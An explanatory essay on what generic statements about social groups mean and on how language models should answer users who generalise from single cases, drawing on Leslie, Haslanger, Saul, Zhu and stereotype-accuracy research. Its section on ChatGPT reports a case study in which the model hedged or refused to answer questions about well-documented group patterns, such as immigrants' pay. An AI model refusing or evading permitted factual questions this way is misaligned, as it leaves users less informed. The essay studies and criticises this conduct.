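# How language models should move from individual cases to claims about social groups

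## What generics and social kinds are

A generic is a general statement about a category that gives no quantity, such as "tigers have stripes", "nurses work nights" or "immigrants work low-wage jobs". Generics are common in encyclopedias and everyday conversation, but philosophers and linguists have disagreed for about fifty years over what makes one true. The disagreement matters in practice when the category is a group of people, because users of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, sometimes describe one or a few people and ask what the story shows about the group. The model can reply with a claim about the person, a number or a generic. Which reply it should give depends partly on what a speaker is committed to by making each kind of statement.

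### Four statements about late nurses

Suppose a user writes that a nurse arrived late for a home visit and asks whether nurses are like that. The answer might contain four kinds of statement.

| Kind of statement | Example | What a speaker asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | "This nurse was late." | One person missed the agreed time on one occasion. | Proof that this nurse came on time. |
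| Sample result | "14 of the 20 nurses asked had been late that month." | A count among the people someone actually asked. | A miscount, or false answers from those 20. No fact about any other nurse bears on it. |
| Population statistic | "Most nurses are late at least once a month." | More than half of all nurses fit the description. | Good evidence that half or fewer do. |
| Generic | "Nurses are late." | Something about nurses as such, with no number. | Theorists disagree. One punctual nurse is not enough. |

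It is easy to confuse a sample result with a population statistic. Fourteen out of twenty nurses is 70%, but that figure describes only those twenty. Concluding something about "most nurses" also requires assuming that the twenty resemble the rest, and they might not if, for example, they all work on one ward with a broken lift. "Most nurses" makes a statement quantified, meaning that it specifies how many, and such a statement concerns prevalence, the share of a group's members who have a given trait. In *The Language of Generalization*, Tessler and Goodman (2016) express the standard meanings of these quantifying words as prevalence thresholds: "some" requires a share above zero and "most" a share above 50%.

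A generic has no such explicit threshold. The linguist Greg Carlson proposed a test for this, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations*. If someone asks how many ravens are black, you can properly answer "most ravens are black" but not "ravens are black."

Grammar alone does not settle whether a sentence is generic. "Nurses are late" can mean that some nurses are late this morning, or that nurses are characteristically late, and only the second reading is generic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the two readings by replacing the noun with a broader one. "Tigers are on the front lawn" is about particular tigers, and it implies that animals are on the front lawn. "Tigers are striped" is generic, and it does not imply that animals are striped. Likewise, if some nurses are late this morning, then some hospital staff are late this morning,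 but if nurses are characteristically late, it does not follow that hospital staff are.

### Exceptions, and why no percentage will do

A single punctual nurse refutes "all nurses are late", but the generic "nurses are late" allows exceptions. *Generics and the Ways of Normality* (Nickel, 2008) makes this part of its definition of the sentences it studies, which can be true despite cases that would refute the matching "all" sentence. One albino raven, for example, refutes "all ravens are black" but not "ravens are black". This makes generics about people hard to challenge with counterexamples. A user who objects that her own nurse is always on time hasn't refuted "nurses are late", and someone defending the generic can dismiss the tenth punctual nurse as easily as the first.

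"All" can be true where a generic is false, so a generic is not just a weakened "all". Nickel points out that if someone painted every living raven white, "all ravens are white" would be true and "ravens are white" would still be false. In a common example from this literature, all nine US Supreme Court justices happen to have even social security numbers. Most people would still be reluctant to accept "Supreme Court justices have even social security numbers", which sounds like a claim about the office.

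People accept some generics about traits that are rare in a group and reject others about traits that are very common, so a generic does not simply mean "most". "Ducks lay eggs" is true although only mature females lay them. "Mosquitoes carry malaria" is true although fewer than 1% of mosquitoes do, as Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024) note in *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026) contrast "lions have manes", which people readily accept, with "lions are male", which they reject, although more lions are male than have manes. More than 80% of books are paperbacks and more than 90% of humans are right-handed, yet "books are paperbacks" and "humans are right-handed" both sound false.

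No single cut-off can separate the true examples from the false ones. A threshold low enough to count the claim about mosquitoes as true would also count the one about male lions as true. Raising it enough to rule out the claim about right-handed humans would also rule out the true claim about ducks. Adding a frequency word can make a false generic true, as in "books are usually paperbacks."

These cases also occur in everyday writing. Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues collected generics from web pages and Reddit comments and used language models to find which of "all", "most" and "some" made the rest of each sentence most predictable. For about 18% of the generics, the best fit was "some". The figure is rough because the method measures word prediction rather than people's considered judgment, but it suggests that a fair number of everyday generics are based on a minority of cases.

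Manes and maleness differ partly in cue validity, which is how strongly having a trait indicates membership of one group rather than another. If a big cat has a mane, it is almost certainly a lion, whereas its being male tells you very little. Lateness has low cue validity too, since learning that somebody at a hospital was late hardly helps you guess whether that person is a nurse. Because cue validity differs from prevalence, counting the group members who have a trait may not be enough to assess a generic, though how people weigh the two is a question for experiments.

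### Rival accounts of what a generic means

The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie holds that generics express the mind's default way of generalising, which is fast, automatic and largely indifferent to numbers. Ralston, in *Reconceptualising the Psychological Theory of Generics*, sets out her conditions for a generic to be true. The exceptions must be "negative", which is to say that they merely lack the trait and do not have some definite rival trait in its place. (A drake simply fails to lay eggs, but it is positively male, which is why "ducks are female" fails.) Beyond that, the requirement depends on the trait:

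- For a trait of a characteristic sort, such as an animal's way of reproducing, it is enough that some members have it. With tools and social groups the trait must instead be the function or purpose of the kind.
- For a striking property, meaning a dangerous or otherwise alarming trait, some members must have it and the others must be disposed to.
- For any other trait, almost all members must have it.

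"Nurses care for the sick" qualifies as a statement of purpose. Lateness is neither the purpose of nursing nor especially alarming, so by these rules "nurses are late" would be true only if almost all nurses were late. An alarming accusation would need far fewer cases, which calls for caution when the accusation is about a group of people.

Ralston objects that Leslie has described when people *judge* generics true, not what the sentences mean, and ordinary speakers may be systematically wrong. In one study he discusses, participants rated sentences from −3 (definitely false) to +3 (definitely true), and "plants are ferns" scored 0.04, marginally on the true side. It would be odd to design a theory of meaning to make such judgments correct. The objection matters for language models too, because a generic that readers would accept may still be false.

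Ariel Cohen's *Generics and Frequency Adverbs as Probability Judgments* (1995) treats generics as claims about relative frequency in the long run, and his later work gives them two ways to be true. "Nurses are late" is true absolutely if a random nurse is more likely than not to be late, and true relatively if a random nurse is more likely to be late than a random member of a comparison group, such as teachers. On the relative reading, the generic might be true if 6% of nurses and 4% of teachers were late. Cohen adds that the condition must hold across every salient division of the group, so the generic would be false if night nurses were late and day nurses were not. Nickel's counterexample is a case in which most Dutch sailors are very bad at sailing, but a larger share of them are superb than of German or French sailors. "Dutchmen are good sailors" then seems false, but Cohen's relative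 reading makes it true.

Nickel's account replaces frequency with normality. His favourite example is "cats are black, white, and ginger". None of these is the colour of most cats, yet the sentence is true because each is a normal colour for a cat. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Between Logic and the World*, which discusses his later book, explains that the predicate determines which kind of normality is relevant: "lay eggs" concerns how an animal produces offspring, and "are female" concerns its sex. Mosquitoes are the difficulty for this account, since it is surely not normal for a mosquito to carry a virus. Applied to people, the account implies that "nurses are late" means lateness is a normal way for a nurse to keep time, which is close to a judgment of the profession.

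Rachel Sterken doubts that generics have one distinctive kind of content. In *Generics in Context* (2015), she argues that every generic contains an unspoken element that works like the word "that", picking out different generalisations in different settings. In an example she takes from Nickel, Dobermans are born with floppy ears, which breeders then cut to a point, so "Dobermans have floppy ears" is true in a discussion of evolution and false in a discussion of dog breeding. Almotahari, in *Generic Cognition*, replies that some of the sentences said to shift in this way are not generics. When the owner of a petting zoo announces that bears are tame, he means all the bears in the zoo. A ward manager who says "nurses are late" while looking at this week's rota may likewise mean all the nurses on it.

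There is also a way to keep the threshold and let it move. In Tessler and Goodman's model a generic is true when prevalence *p* exceeds a threshold *θ*, but the listener does not know *θ* and has to reason about it:

belief in *p* after hearing the generic ∝ prior belief in *p* × probability that *θ* < *p*

If the listener starts with no idea of *p*, and every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the last term is *p*, and her average estimate of prevalence rises from one half to two thirds. The result changes with what she already knows about other categories. Many kinds of animal lay no eggs, so "robins lay eggs" moves her estimate towards the true figure of about half. But she already expects roughly half of any bird species to be female, so "robins are female" could only make her estimate too high, and a sensible speaker would not say it.

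Under all of these accounts, one late nurse is not enough to make "nurses are late" true. The accounts disagree about what would be enough, and ordinary speakers disagree too. Cohen observed that people's judgments about generics vary considerably, while their judgments about sentences with "usually" are much more uniform. A writer who uses a generic therefore has less control over how readers understand the claim than one who uses "usually".

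### Groups of people as kinds

A social kind is a category of people, such as a nationality, gender, religion or occupation, that supports inferences about its members. Someone who learns that Ana is a nurse can reasonably guess that she has had clinical training and knows how to take a blood pressure. Learning that she was born on a Tuesday supports no further guesses, so people born on Tuesdays are a category but not a social kind. A social-kind term is a word or phrase that names a social kind, such as "nurses" or "people who work as nurses". *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) lists social kinds such as Quakers beside natural kinds and artifacts as things generics can be about, and the grammar is the same for all three. Stereotypes also take this form. *The Natural Probability Theory of Stereotypes* (Stegenga, 2024) defines a stereotype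 as a belief or claim that a group of people has a particular feature, such as "Canadians are nice".

*Not What, But How* (2026) uses three criteria to identify generalising statements in model answers: the statement contains a term for a group identity, takes one of a few grammatical forms (such as the bare plural "nurses"), and attributes lasting characteristics to the group as a whole. Its definition requires the trait to apply to *all* members, which is stricter than what most speakers mean by a generic.

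People can agree that a group shows a pattern but disagree about its cause. Psychological essentialism is the belief that members of a category share a hidden underlying nature that causes their traits. Someone who thinks this way about nurses believes they are born with a caring disposition, not trained into it, and would keep it if they changed careers. A structural explanation attributes a group pattern to laws, institutions, norms or circumstances outside the members. For example, nurses work nights because patients need care at all hours and hospitals schedule staff to provide it. If nurses are often late for home visits, the reason may be a schedule that allows ten minutes for a twenty-minute drive. In that case, a better schedule would remove the lateness without any change in the nurses.

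"Nurses are late" doesn't indicate which explanation is right. Some psychologists suspect that hearers assume the explanation is an essence that nurses share, and have run experiments to test this.

### From case to group, and from group to case

Two inferences connect individuals with groups. One goes from the group to the individual. For example, if nurses work nights and Ana is a nurse, then Ana probably works nights. Logicians call this reasoning defeasible because further information can overturn the conclusion without showing that any premise was false. We might learn, for instance, that Ana works in a clinic that closes at five. Kirkpatrick and Sterken use the traditional example of Tweety, a bird that presumably flies, until we learn that Tweety is a penguin.

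The other inference, which is the subject of this report, runs from the individual to the group, as when someone concludes from one late nurse that nurses are late. It needs different evidence, because the question is now whether there is a pattern at all, rather than whether Ana is an exception to one. It also depends heavily on the trait. Tessler and Goodman use the example of "wugs", an invented kind of creature. If you see several wugs with two legs, you may well infer that all wugs have two legs, but one wug's broken wing is much weaker evidence about the wings of other wugs. A nurse's lateness on one afternoon looks more like the broken wing than the two legs.

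A bad inference from one case to the group also affects more people than a bad inference from the group to Ana, which leads to a wrong judgment only about her. The inference to the group gives a false description of every nurse, and a listener will then use that description to misjudge the next one.

A person who tells a friend that nurses are late does limited harm, and the friend may know the speaker well enough to discount the claim. A language model answers many people, so any habit in how it words these replies repeats across their conversations. It usually cannot check whether the nurse really was late or whether the user forgot to mention the snow. The stories are also not a fair sample, since people are more likely to write in about a visit that went wrong. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when cases reach us because they have the trait in question. If a thousand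 users each describe a late nurse and the model replies that nurses are late, each user receives a claim about a whole profession based on one story, without any count of the nurses who came on time.

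## Should a model make unquantified claims about groups at all?

Suppose one user tells a chatbot about a colleague who gave way every time her manager interrupted her, and asks whether women are submissive. Another describes a Black friend whom a letting agent turned away from a flat that was still on the market, and asks whether Black people face discrimination. Neither story establishes anything about a whole group. But the model has been trained on much other evidence about women and about housing, so it can give both users an informed answer. The question is whether that answer should ever be a generic, meaning an unquantified claim about the group.

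A rule against generics would exclude stereotypes such as "Women are submissive", but also claims such as "Black people face discrimination", which describes how other people treat a group. Several philosophers and psychologists think that generics about people do harm that statements with numbers mostly avoid. Their critics reply that the generic form doesn't cause the harm, and that injustice would be hard to describe without generics.

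### The case for avoiding generics

Leslie's *The Original Sin of Cognition* (2017) is about how fast people turn against a group after one frightening event. Saul (2017), in *Are Generics Especially Pernicious?*, recounts Leslie's historical cases: prejudice against Muslims after September 11th, hostility to Algerians in 1920s France after a single incident, and the prejudice against Africans and Native Americans that English travel writing encouraged. In each case people condemned a whole group on the basis of a few instances of bad behaviour.

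People do not generalise from a shocking case with every category. Someone who hears that an office chair exploded and killed somebody does not conclude that office chairs explode. On Leslie's account, people generalise this way only if they think that belonging to the category is a good predictor of the danger, meaning that the other members would do the same if they had the opportunity. People usually cannot observe what the members are disposed to do, so they go by whether the members seem to share a hidden nature, as mosquitoes do and office chairs do not. Muslims may also seem to share one to someone who knows few of them, and a single attack can be enough to make people accept that "Muslims are terrorists". That claim is false on Leslie's theory, because being a Muslim is a poor predictor of terrorism.

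In this argument, generics both express the hasty conclusion and help spread the belief in hidden natures that led to it. Part of the evidence comes from experiments about an invented people called Zarpies. Leslie infers that if adults used fewer generics and labels for racial, ethnic and religious groups, children might grow up believing less strongly in such natures. Those children should then be slower to blame a whole group for what one member did.

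*What a Loaded Generalization* (Wodak, Leslie and Rhodes, 2015) gives a more comic example of generalizing from one case. The humorist James Thurber collected sweeping statements, and one of his favourites was "Generals are afraid of their daughters." The woman who said it had heard a single anecdote about how one General Wavell reacted when his three daughters told him off. In a less funny example, a 2003 story in the British newspaper *The Sun* accused asylum seekers of barbecuing the Queen's swans. The story was based on false information about one incident, in which somebody had pushed a swan along in a shopping trolley.

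One reason to avoid generics is that they are hard to reject once someone has used them. Counterexamples do not refute them, and a speaker can change what the sentence means when challenged. Suppose someone says that women are submissive, and you show that most are not. The speaker can reply that women still tend to be. If you show that they have no such tendency, he can say that they ought to be. (Some generics express an ideal from the start, as when a father tells his crying son that boys don't cry.) Wodak and colleagues point out that even a successful denial leaves in place the assumption that women have a distinctive nature. To reject that assumption too, you have to interrupt the conversation to comment on its wording, which people rarely welcome.

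They suggest asking the speaker for a probability. Someone who says that Muslims are terrorists then has to say what percentage of Muslims commit terrorist acts. A model that avoids generics can still answer the user, ideally by giving such a figure without being asked. This helps the user with the deferential colleague, because "submissive" has to be defined as something countable before there can be a figure. The model could report how often women and men give way when interrupted in a meeting, if anyone has counted. For the user with the Black friend, it could cite a survey of renters.

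Wodak and colleagues reject a complete ban on unquantified claims, or generics, as crude, and call it "Abstinence Only". "Surgeons wear scrubs" does no harm, and "friends don't let friends drive drunk" does some good. They add that a ban would not be enough anyway, because people often remember quantified statements as generics. They say they are not sure what the right policy is.

### A false suggestion in a true sentence

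Asking for a percentage works well when the percentage is small, but less well when the numbers support the stereotype. The philosopher Sally Haslanger considers the second case in *Ideology, Generics, and Common Ground* (2011), and argues that we should deny that women are submissive even if every woman is.

Haslanger's argument depends on what philosophers call the common ground, which is what people take for granted when they talk. It can grow without anyone stating what is added. If a colleague tells you that she will miss a meeting because she has to collect her son from the campus daycare, you will probably conclude that she has a small child, though she has not said so. Haslanger thinks a generic adds to the common ground in a similar way. Someone who says that Fs are G ordinarily suggests that they are G because of what it is to be an F. For example, "Women have noses" is true, but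 a natural reply would be "Yes, well, humans have noses", because the speaker seems to suggest that being a woman has something to do with having a nose.

The generic "women are submissive" suggests that women are submissive by nature. Haslanger thinks this is false, and that where women defer to men at work and at home, they do so because of the social relations they live in. If nobody objects to the generic, the false explanation joins the common ground of shared assumptions, where people rarely notice it and find it hard to dislodge. She therefore recommends denying the generic to block what it conveys. People do the same when they say "He's not meeting a woman, he's meeting his wife!", which rejects the hint of an affair even though the wife is a woman.

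If a model follows this advice and says only "no" when women in some setting do defer more often than men, the user may conclude that there is no difference to explain. The model should also state the facts, and another of Haslanger's examples shows how. She is a vegetarian who denies that cows are food, but she would accept "cows are food, given existing social practices." The added words cancel the suggestion that cows are food by nature. A model could likewise write that women in a certain firm defer to men more often because men there decide who gets promoted. That sentence gives a place and a cause without implying anything about women as such.

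Haslanger also considers whether her argument rules out the generics that feminists and anti-racists rely on, such as "women are oppressed" and "Blacks in the United States suffer racism." The first could suggest that women are oppressed by nature, which she does not want to say. She considers two defences of such generics. The first is that the context removes this suggestion, because speakers are clearly criticising a practice. The second accepts that being a woman is connected with being oppressed, in the way that being poor is connected with having no political voice. On some theories of gender, including one that Haslanger has defended, subordination is part of what it is for society to treat someone as a woman. It does not follow that Sally, who is a woman, is oppressed by *her* nature, just as a bachelor is not unmarried by nature. Haslanger is not convinced that this second defence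 works.

The appeal to context is simpler, but it depends on the audience. At a feminist conference, nobody will take "women are oppressed" to mean that oppression suits women. A chatbot's readers include people who think groups bring bad treatment on themselves, and for them the context may not rule out that reading. "Black people face discrimination" is less likely to be misread this way than "women are oppressed", because discrimination is something other people do, but a model still has reason to say who discriminates.

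### The case for keeping generics

Jennifer Saul shares the worry about prejudice but thinks that focusing on generics is a mistaken way to fight it. Her objection to Haslanger concerns what speakers imply. If a professor's letter of recommendation for a philosophy student praises only the student's handwriting, readers have to assume that the professor thinks little of the student's philosophy, because otherwise the letter makes no sense as a helpful one. Saul argues that generics rarely require a comparable assumption about natures. Hearers can make sense of "women are submissive" without assuming that the speaker has any theory of what women are, though they do have to assume that the speaker thinks being a woman is relevant to being submissive. "People with tonsils are violent" sounds bizarre because we can't see what tonsils would have to do with violence.

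But if generics convey that a group is relevant, quantified statements can too. A shopkeeper who noticed Saul's feminist tote bag told her that many Asian men are abusive to women. The statement has a quantifier and is true, as it would be of men from any ethnic group. It was still objectionable because mentioning ethnicity implied that ethnicity mattered.

This is a serious difficulty for the idea that adding a quantifier solves the problem. "Many women are submissive" avoids the generic form but is hardly an improvement, because many people in a group of four billion will have almost any trait. A comparison is more informative. If a model reports that women gave way in 30% of interruptions and men in 28% (invented figures), the reader can see that being a woman made little difference. Saul accepts that social scientists can report how groups compare without suggesting a connection between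 group and trait, since they are trying to find out whether there is one. So her argument weakens the case for "many" and "some" much more than the case for statistics.

Saul also finds a tension in Leslie's argument. If people leap from one frightening incident to a belief about the group, they do so before anyone utters a generic, and changing the words may not prevent it. Leslie remarks that many of the English explorers were responsible reporters who avoided broad generalisations. Their readers still formed the stereotypes from the individual incidents. The swan headline also slandered asylum seekers, although it was not a generic by the broader-noun test, because it implies that people are barbecuing swans.

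However, the two claims in Leslie's argument are compatible. People may generalise from incidents without any help from language, and may then use generics to pass the conclusion on to others who never heard of the incident. Someone who knows nothing about General Wavell can still pick up the idea that generals fear their daughters. If a model doesn't pass on such conclusions, its readers will still generalise hastily, but they will have fewer of these conclusions to repeat.

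Katherine Ritchie's *Should We Use Racial and Gender Generics?* (2019) defends some uses of generics. Many generics are true only if the group and the trait are systematically connected, and Ritchie argues that this makes them the best means we have of describing structural violence and discrimination. On this view, someone who says that Black people face discrimination is saying that the incidents have a common source in how institutions and other people treat Black people, so that even a Black person who has not yet experienced discrimination is exposed to it.

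A percentage can miss some of the people whom discrimination affects. If 10 of every 100 Black renters in a city report that an agent turned them down last year because of their race, agents may also have turned down some of the other 90 and given a false reason. Others among the 90 may have stayed away from districts where they expected a refusal. Discrimination would have limited where both of these groups could live, but the 10% figure doesn't count them.

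The example counts against a bare prevalence figure more than against numbers in general. Researchers can send letting agents pairs of applications that match in everything except the applicant's apparent race, and the gap between the two reply rates directly measures the difference in treatment. A model could report that gap without ever using the generic "Black people face discrimination". But the answer would lose breadth, because each experiment covers one market in one place, while the generic connects housing with hiring, policing and much else.

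If discrimination deserves a generic because it is systematic, this defence must explain why women's deference doesn't, since Haslanger thinks that it also has a systematic social cause. Part of the answer is that "face discrimination" already refers to something outside the group, whereas "submissive" describes a person's character, so a reader who wants to know why women are submissive will probably look for the cause in women. *Giving Generic Language Another Thought* (Neufeld, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) reviews the experiments and reaches a similar conclusion, that the effect of a generic depends heavily on its content and not on its form alone. Its example is "girls play with dolls". A caring disposition in girls would explain the pattern, but so would toy shops that put the dolls in the girls' section.

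### How ChatGPT handled such questions

The philosopher Tiffany Zhu (2026), in *How Should AI Talk About Us?*, applies this debate to chatbots. Her evidence comes from conversations she held with ChatGPT-3.5 between November 2023 and February 2024. Because hers is a case study without a dataset, it can show that a kind of reply occurred but not how often. The model is also several generations old, so the study can't show whether current models behave the same way.

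ChatGPT sometimes generalised about the group, sometimes hedged, and sometimes refused to generalise. It was inconsistent, and it hedged or refused even when the generic reflected a pattern that Zhu regards as well documented. One of her examples is "women are more likely to get attacked while walking alone at night." Another, from her talk *How should AI talk about us?*, is the prompt "Do immigrants hold lower-paying jobs?" She describes some of the replies as over-censorship and says that they played down structural inequalities.

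Suppose a user asks a chatbot about immigrants' pay and gets the well-meant reply that immigrants are a diverse group and that we should avoid generalising. This is all true, but it tells her nothing about pay, and she may come away thinking that belief in a pay gap is a prejudice. Zhu objects to such replies on ethical grounds and because they are less accurate and informative.

Some hedges don't deserve this criticism. The sentence about women walking at night leaves open whether the comparison is with men or with women who walk in company, and whether "attacked" covers robbery as well as sexual assault. The answer may depend on the reading. Asking which comparison the user has in mind would therefore help a chatbot answer, unlike adding that everyone's experience is unique.

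Zhu considers four rules that might make chatbots more consistent: banning generics about social groups, requiring a minimum amount of supporting data, blocking generics about vulnerable groups, and adding a standard disclaimer. She finds significant trade-offs in each and adopts none as the solution. The stereotype about women and the report of discrimination help illustrate these trade-offs.

A ban on unquantified claims about groups would stop the model from saying that women are submissive, but also from saying that Black people face discrimination or that surgeons wear scrubs. If Saul is right, the model could still make insinuations by using "many."

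A data threshold would let the model use a generic once enough evidence supported it. But a threshold for prevalence would misjudge either "ducks lay eggs" or "humans are right-handed." It also wouldn't answer Haslanger's objection. If most women in some society were submissive, "women are submissive" would pass, even though it suggests that they are submissive by nature. In the same society, a claim that women face discrimination might fail because nobody had paid for a survey.

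Blocking unquantified claims about vulnerable groups would protect women and Black people from stereotypes, but it would also prevent the model from describing what makes them vulnerable. The model could state in general terms that landlords want reliable tenants but not that Black tenants face discrimination from landlords. Someone would also have to list the vulnerable groups, and a group can be vulnerable in one country and dominant in another.

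The standard disclaimer can do too little to correct a stereotype, yet cast undue doubt on a report of discrimination. It is usually an individuation hedge, a reminder that members of the group differ from one another. Adding it to "women are submissive" changes very little, because anyone who believes the stereotype already accepts that there are exceptions. It can even make the stereotype sound more reasonable. Adding it to "Black people face discrimination" may suggest that the problem lies in individual experience and that the pattern is doubtful.

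Zhu proposes permitting generics about social groups when the chatbot clarifies their scope and fungibility. Scope concerns where, when and to whom the generalisation applies. Things are fungible when one can stand in for another, as any ten-pound note can for any other, so the chatbot clarifies fungibility by saying whether what is true of the group can be assumed of any particular member. An individuation hedge can make this second clarification if it fits the claim. For example, the chatbot might say that immigrants in a given country earn less on average, but that this does not indicate what the user's immigrant neighbour earns, since some immigrants are surgeons.

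The proposal separates the two test sentences better than the four rules do, because trying to state the scope of a generic can reveal that it was not worth asserting. "Black people face discrimination" improves when the model names the country and the market, describes what agents do, and says that the pattern does not show what happened to this friend on this afternoon. But once the model specifies that "Women are submissive" concerns, say, interruptions at meetings in firms run by men, little remains of the general statement about women, and the honest course is to drop it and keep the specific one.

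Scope and fungibility do not fully address Haslanger's worry, though. "Women in this firm are submissive, though not all of them" has a clear scope and a reminder about individuals, but it still prompts readers to look for the cause in the women. The model must also state the cause. If it does not know the cause, it can say that the figures do not establish one.

To put her proposal into practice, Zhu recommends Interdisciplinary Expert-Driven Counterfactual Dialogue. The name suggests that specialists from several fields would shape the answers, and that the conversation would include questions about how things might have been different. Asking whether immigrants would still earn less if employers recognised their foreign qualifications, for example, usefully directs attention to their circumstances rather than their nature. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) also treats the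 problem as one of conduct over a whole conversation. In its framework, a model gathers information, asks the user questions, hedges and revises. The paper concludes that fixed benchmarks alone cannot test this ability.

A dialogue takes time, and many users want a two-line answer. Wodak and colleagues also worry that people who comment on wording annoy their friends. But a chatbot is better placed to do so, because a user who asks it whether women are submissive has invited an explanation. Zhu remarks in her talk that it can be a good thing that these systems are not human.

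### Where the disagreement is about facts

The two sides disagree less than the word "avoid" suggests. Wodak and colleagues accept harmless generics, Haslanger accepts some that are stated with their social cause, and Saul agrees that generics about groups can cause trouble. None of them would want the model to agree with the stereotype about women. They would differ over how readily it should use generics to describe discrimination, and much of that difference depends on how readers respond to words.

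Leslie's case for changing the way we talk depends on generics encouraging belief in hidden natures more than comparable statements with "most" or "many" do. If the quantified statements have the same effect, Saul is right that the generic form is the wrong target. Neufeld and colleagues report that recent experiments have found a weaker and less distinctive link between generics and this belief than the early ones did. A generic can also be true when only a small minority of a group has the trait, and it will mislead readers who assume that nearly everyone in the group has it.

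Either policy could fail if readers forget the details. If they remember "30% of women" as "women" a week later, the benefit of giving the figure is temporary. The same may happen to the clarifications that Zhu recommends. A reader who is told that agents discriminate against Black tenants may later remember only that Black people have trouble renting, and supply her own reason. Haslanger's qualification "given existing social practices" works only as long as readers remember it along with the claim.

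Finally, a model's refusal to generalize may affect what users believe about a group. Zhu, in objecting to ChatGPT, assumes that vague answers leave users less well informed about inequality. Some users may instead look for the figures elsewhere, and others may suspect that the chatbot is hiding an unwelcome truth, which would make the stereotype more attractive. An experiment could test this by giving different users a generic, a statistic, a qualified generic or a refusal, and asking them some days later what they believe about the group and why.

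## Should claims about people need more evidence than other claims?

Suppose equally good surveys support two claims: that unemployed people smoke more cannabis than people with jobs, and that wealthy young people smoke more than poorer ones. The first could further harm a group that many people already look down on, while the second is unlikely to hurt anyone much. In *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, Gardiner finds it implausible that the two claims should need different amounts of evidence. She defends evidentialism, the view that only evidence determines whether a belief is justified. Her opponents accept moral encroachment, the thesis that a belief or assertion can need more evidence when being wrong would be morally worse.

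For a language model, the dispute is about how much evidence justifies asserting a claim. A user's story about one late nurse doesn't justify a claim about nurses, whether or not claims about people need more evidence than other claims. But the model may also have evidence from surveys, and the question then is whether evidence good enough for a claim about trees is also good enough for a claim about Muslims.

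### One standard for every group

*Unasked Questions About Stereotype Accuracy* (Jussim, Stevens and Honeycutt, 2018) describes what can happen when scholars treat one topic more gently than others. For about seventy years from the 1920s, most psychologists who wrote about stereotypes called them inaccurate without checking. The classic works that made this claim cited no study comparing ordinary people's beliefs about groups with the facts. Jussim and colleagues suspect that political sympathies and fear for reputations played a part, though they admit that nobody can be sure. They also mention "forbidden base rates". A base rate is how common a trait is in a population, and a forbidden one would improve a prediction but offends people too much for them to use it.

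This history shows the risk of any rule that demands extra evidence only for unwelcome claims. The claim that stereotypes are inaccurate was welcome, so under such a rule it would have needed less evidence.

Jussim and colleagues count any belief about a group or its members as a stereotype, whether true or false. To test a stereotype's accuracy, a researcher has to measure the belief, find a criterion for what the group is really like, and compare the two. For example, she could ask people what percentage of nurses are men and compare their answers with the census figure. Other criteria include pooled studies of group differences and self-reports from representative samples. Attitudes such as "I don't like the Dutch" and "girls should wear pink" may matter a great deal, but they can't be accurate or inaccurate because they don't describe a group.

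Researchers usually compare the guesses with the facts by calculating a correlation, which is 1 when the two rise and fall exactly in line and 0 when there is no such relation. The correlation can be high even when the errors are large. If men make up 10%, 20% and 30% of the workers in three occupations and somebody guesses 50%, 60% and 70%, the correlation is 1 although every guess is 40 percentage points too high. Researchers therefore also measure how far each guess is from the true figure.

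Jussim and colleagues report that beliefs about race, ethnicity and sex in the United States and Canada correlate with the facts at an average of .70 or higher when researchers first average everyone's guesses, and above .40 for individuals. The average guess is more accurate than most individual guesses because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The errors are no more likely to exaggerate real differences than to understate them. SPSP's *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, a summary of this research, counts more than 50 studies and notes that these results are strong for social psychology, where fewer than 5% of all effects exceed .50. But a user who asks a chatbot about a group is one individual, and a correlation of .40 accounts for only 16% of the variation in the facts.

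Outside North America, beliefs about groups have a mixed record of accuracy. Beliefs about national character, such as which nations are outgoing or conscientious, were almost completely inaccurate when researchers checked them against personality questionnaires. But a study that checked them against behaviour found high accuracy, so the result can depend on the measure used. People had little idea what different ethnic groups in Finland value, but Danes estimated very well how likely members of 70 immigrant groups were to receive public assistance. Americans know which way liberals and conservatives differ but exaggerate the gap, often by half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people are spread) or more.

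These findings refute the general claim that stereotypes are inaccurate, but they don't justify a model in asserting any particular one. A model that has the census figure doesn't need the public's estimate of it. The research also measures beliefs people already hold, which may draw on years of news, schooling and acquaintance, rather than conclusions drawn from a single story. A model that held claims about people to the same standard as other claims would look for a count of late nurses as it would for late trains, and it would not make the claim without one.

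### Beliefs without numbers

Some psychologists object that these tests miss much of what people believe about groups, because many of those beliefs are generics. Someone may believe that Muslims are terrorists and still estimate, correctly, that hardly any Muslims commit terrorist acts. A researcher who asks her for a percentage will record the accurate estimate but miss the generic belief, which may be what leads her to move away from a Muslim passenger on a train.

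The standards that Jussim and colleagues set suggest that anyone who calls these generic beliefs inaccurate must also show that people hold them, say what would make them true, and compare them with the facts. Philosophers disagree about what would make them true, so a critic who declares all generic stereotypes false repeats the old mistake of judging before checking the evidence. Jussim and colleagues also argue that a belief of the form "some of them have this trait" can work as a rough base rate, which a researcher can check.

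The reply is fair, but it limits what the studies show. If no one can say what would make a generic true, the high correlations are evidence only about people's estimates, and "people's beliefs about groups are accurate" goes beyond what the studies measured. The same problem affects a model that tries to apply one standard of evidence to everything it says. It can estimate the probability that more than half of nurses were late last month, but it can't put a probability on "nurses are late" until it has settled what the sentence means.

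### Moral reasons for a higher bar

In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, Basu uses a waiter called Spencer to test the view that all claims need the same standard of evidence. Spencer has read studies which found that Black diners in the United States tip less on average than white diners. When a Black diner sits in his section, he believes that this diner will tip worse than the white diners. He says he bears no ill will and is only following the facts. Basu asks readers to take his account of himself at face value as far as they can, but to grant that he still wrongs the diner. She then tries to identify what the wrong is.

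Basu argues that a belief can wrong someone even if it has no consequences. She imagines a security guard who believes that a customer, Jada, has stolen the handbag she is carrying. He hates his employer and doesn't care about theft, so he lets her pass exactly as he would if he thought the bag was hers. Basu thinks he has still wronged Jada, since people care what others believe of them. She agrees that one such belief can make others more likely, but she doesn't think the habits of mind that produce these beliefs fully explain the wrong. In *Radical Moral Encroachment*, she concludes that the evidence a belief needs can depend on the moral stakes.

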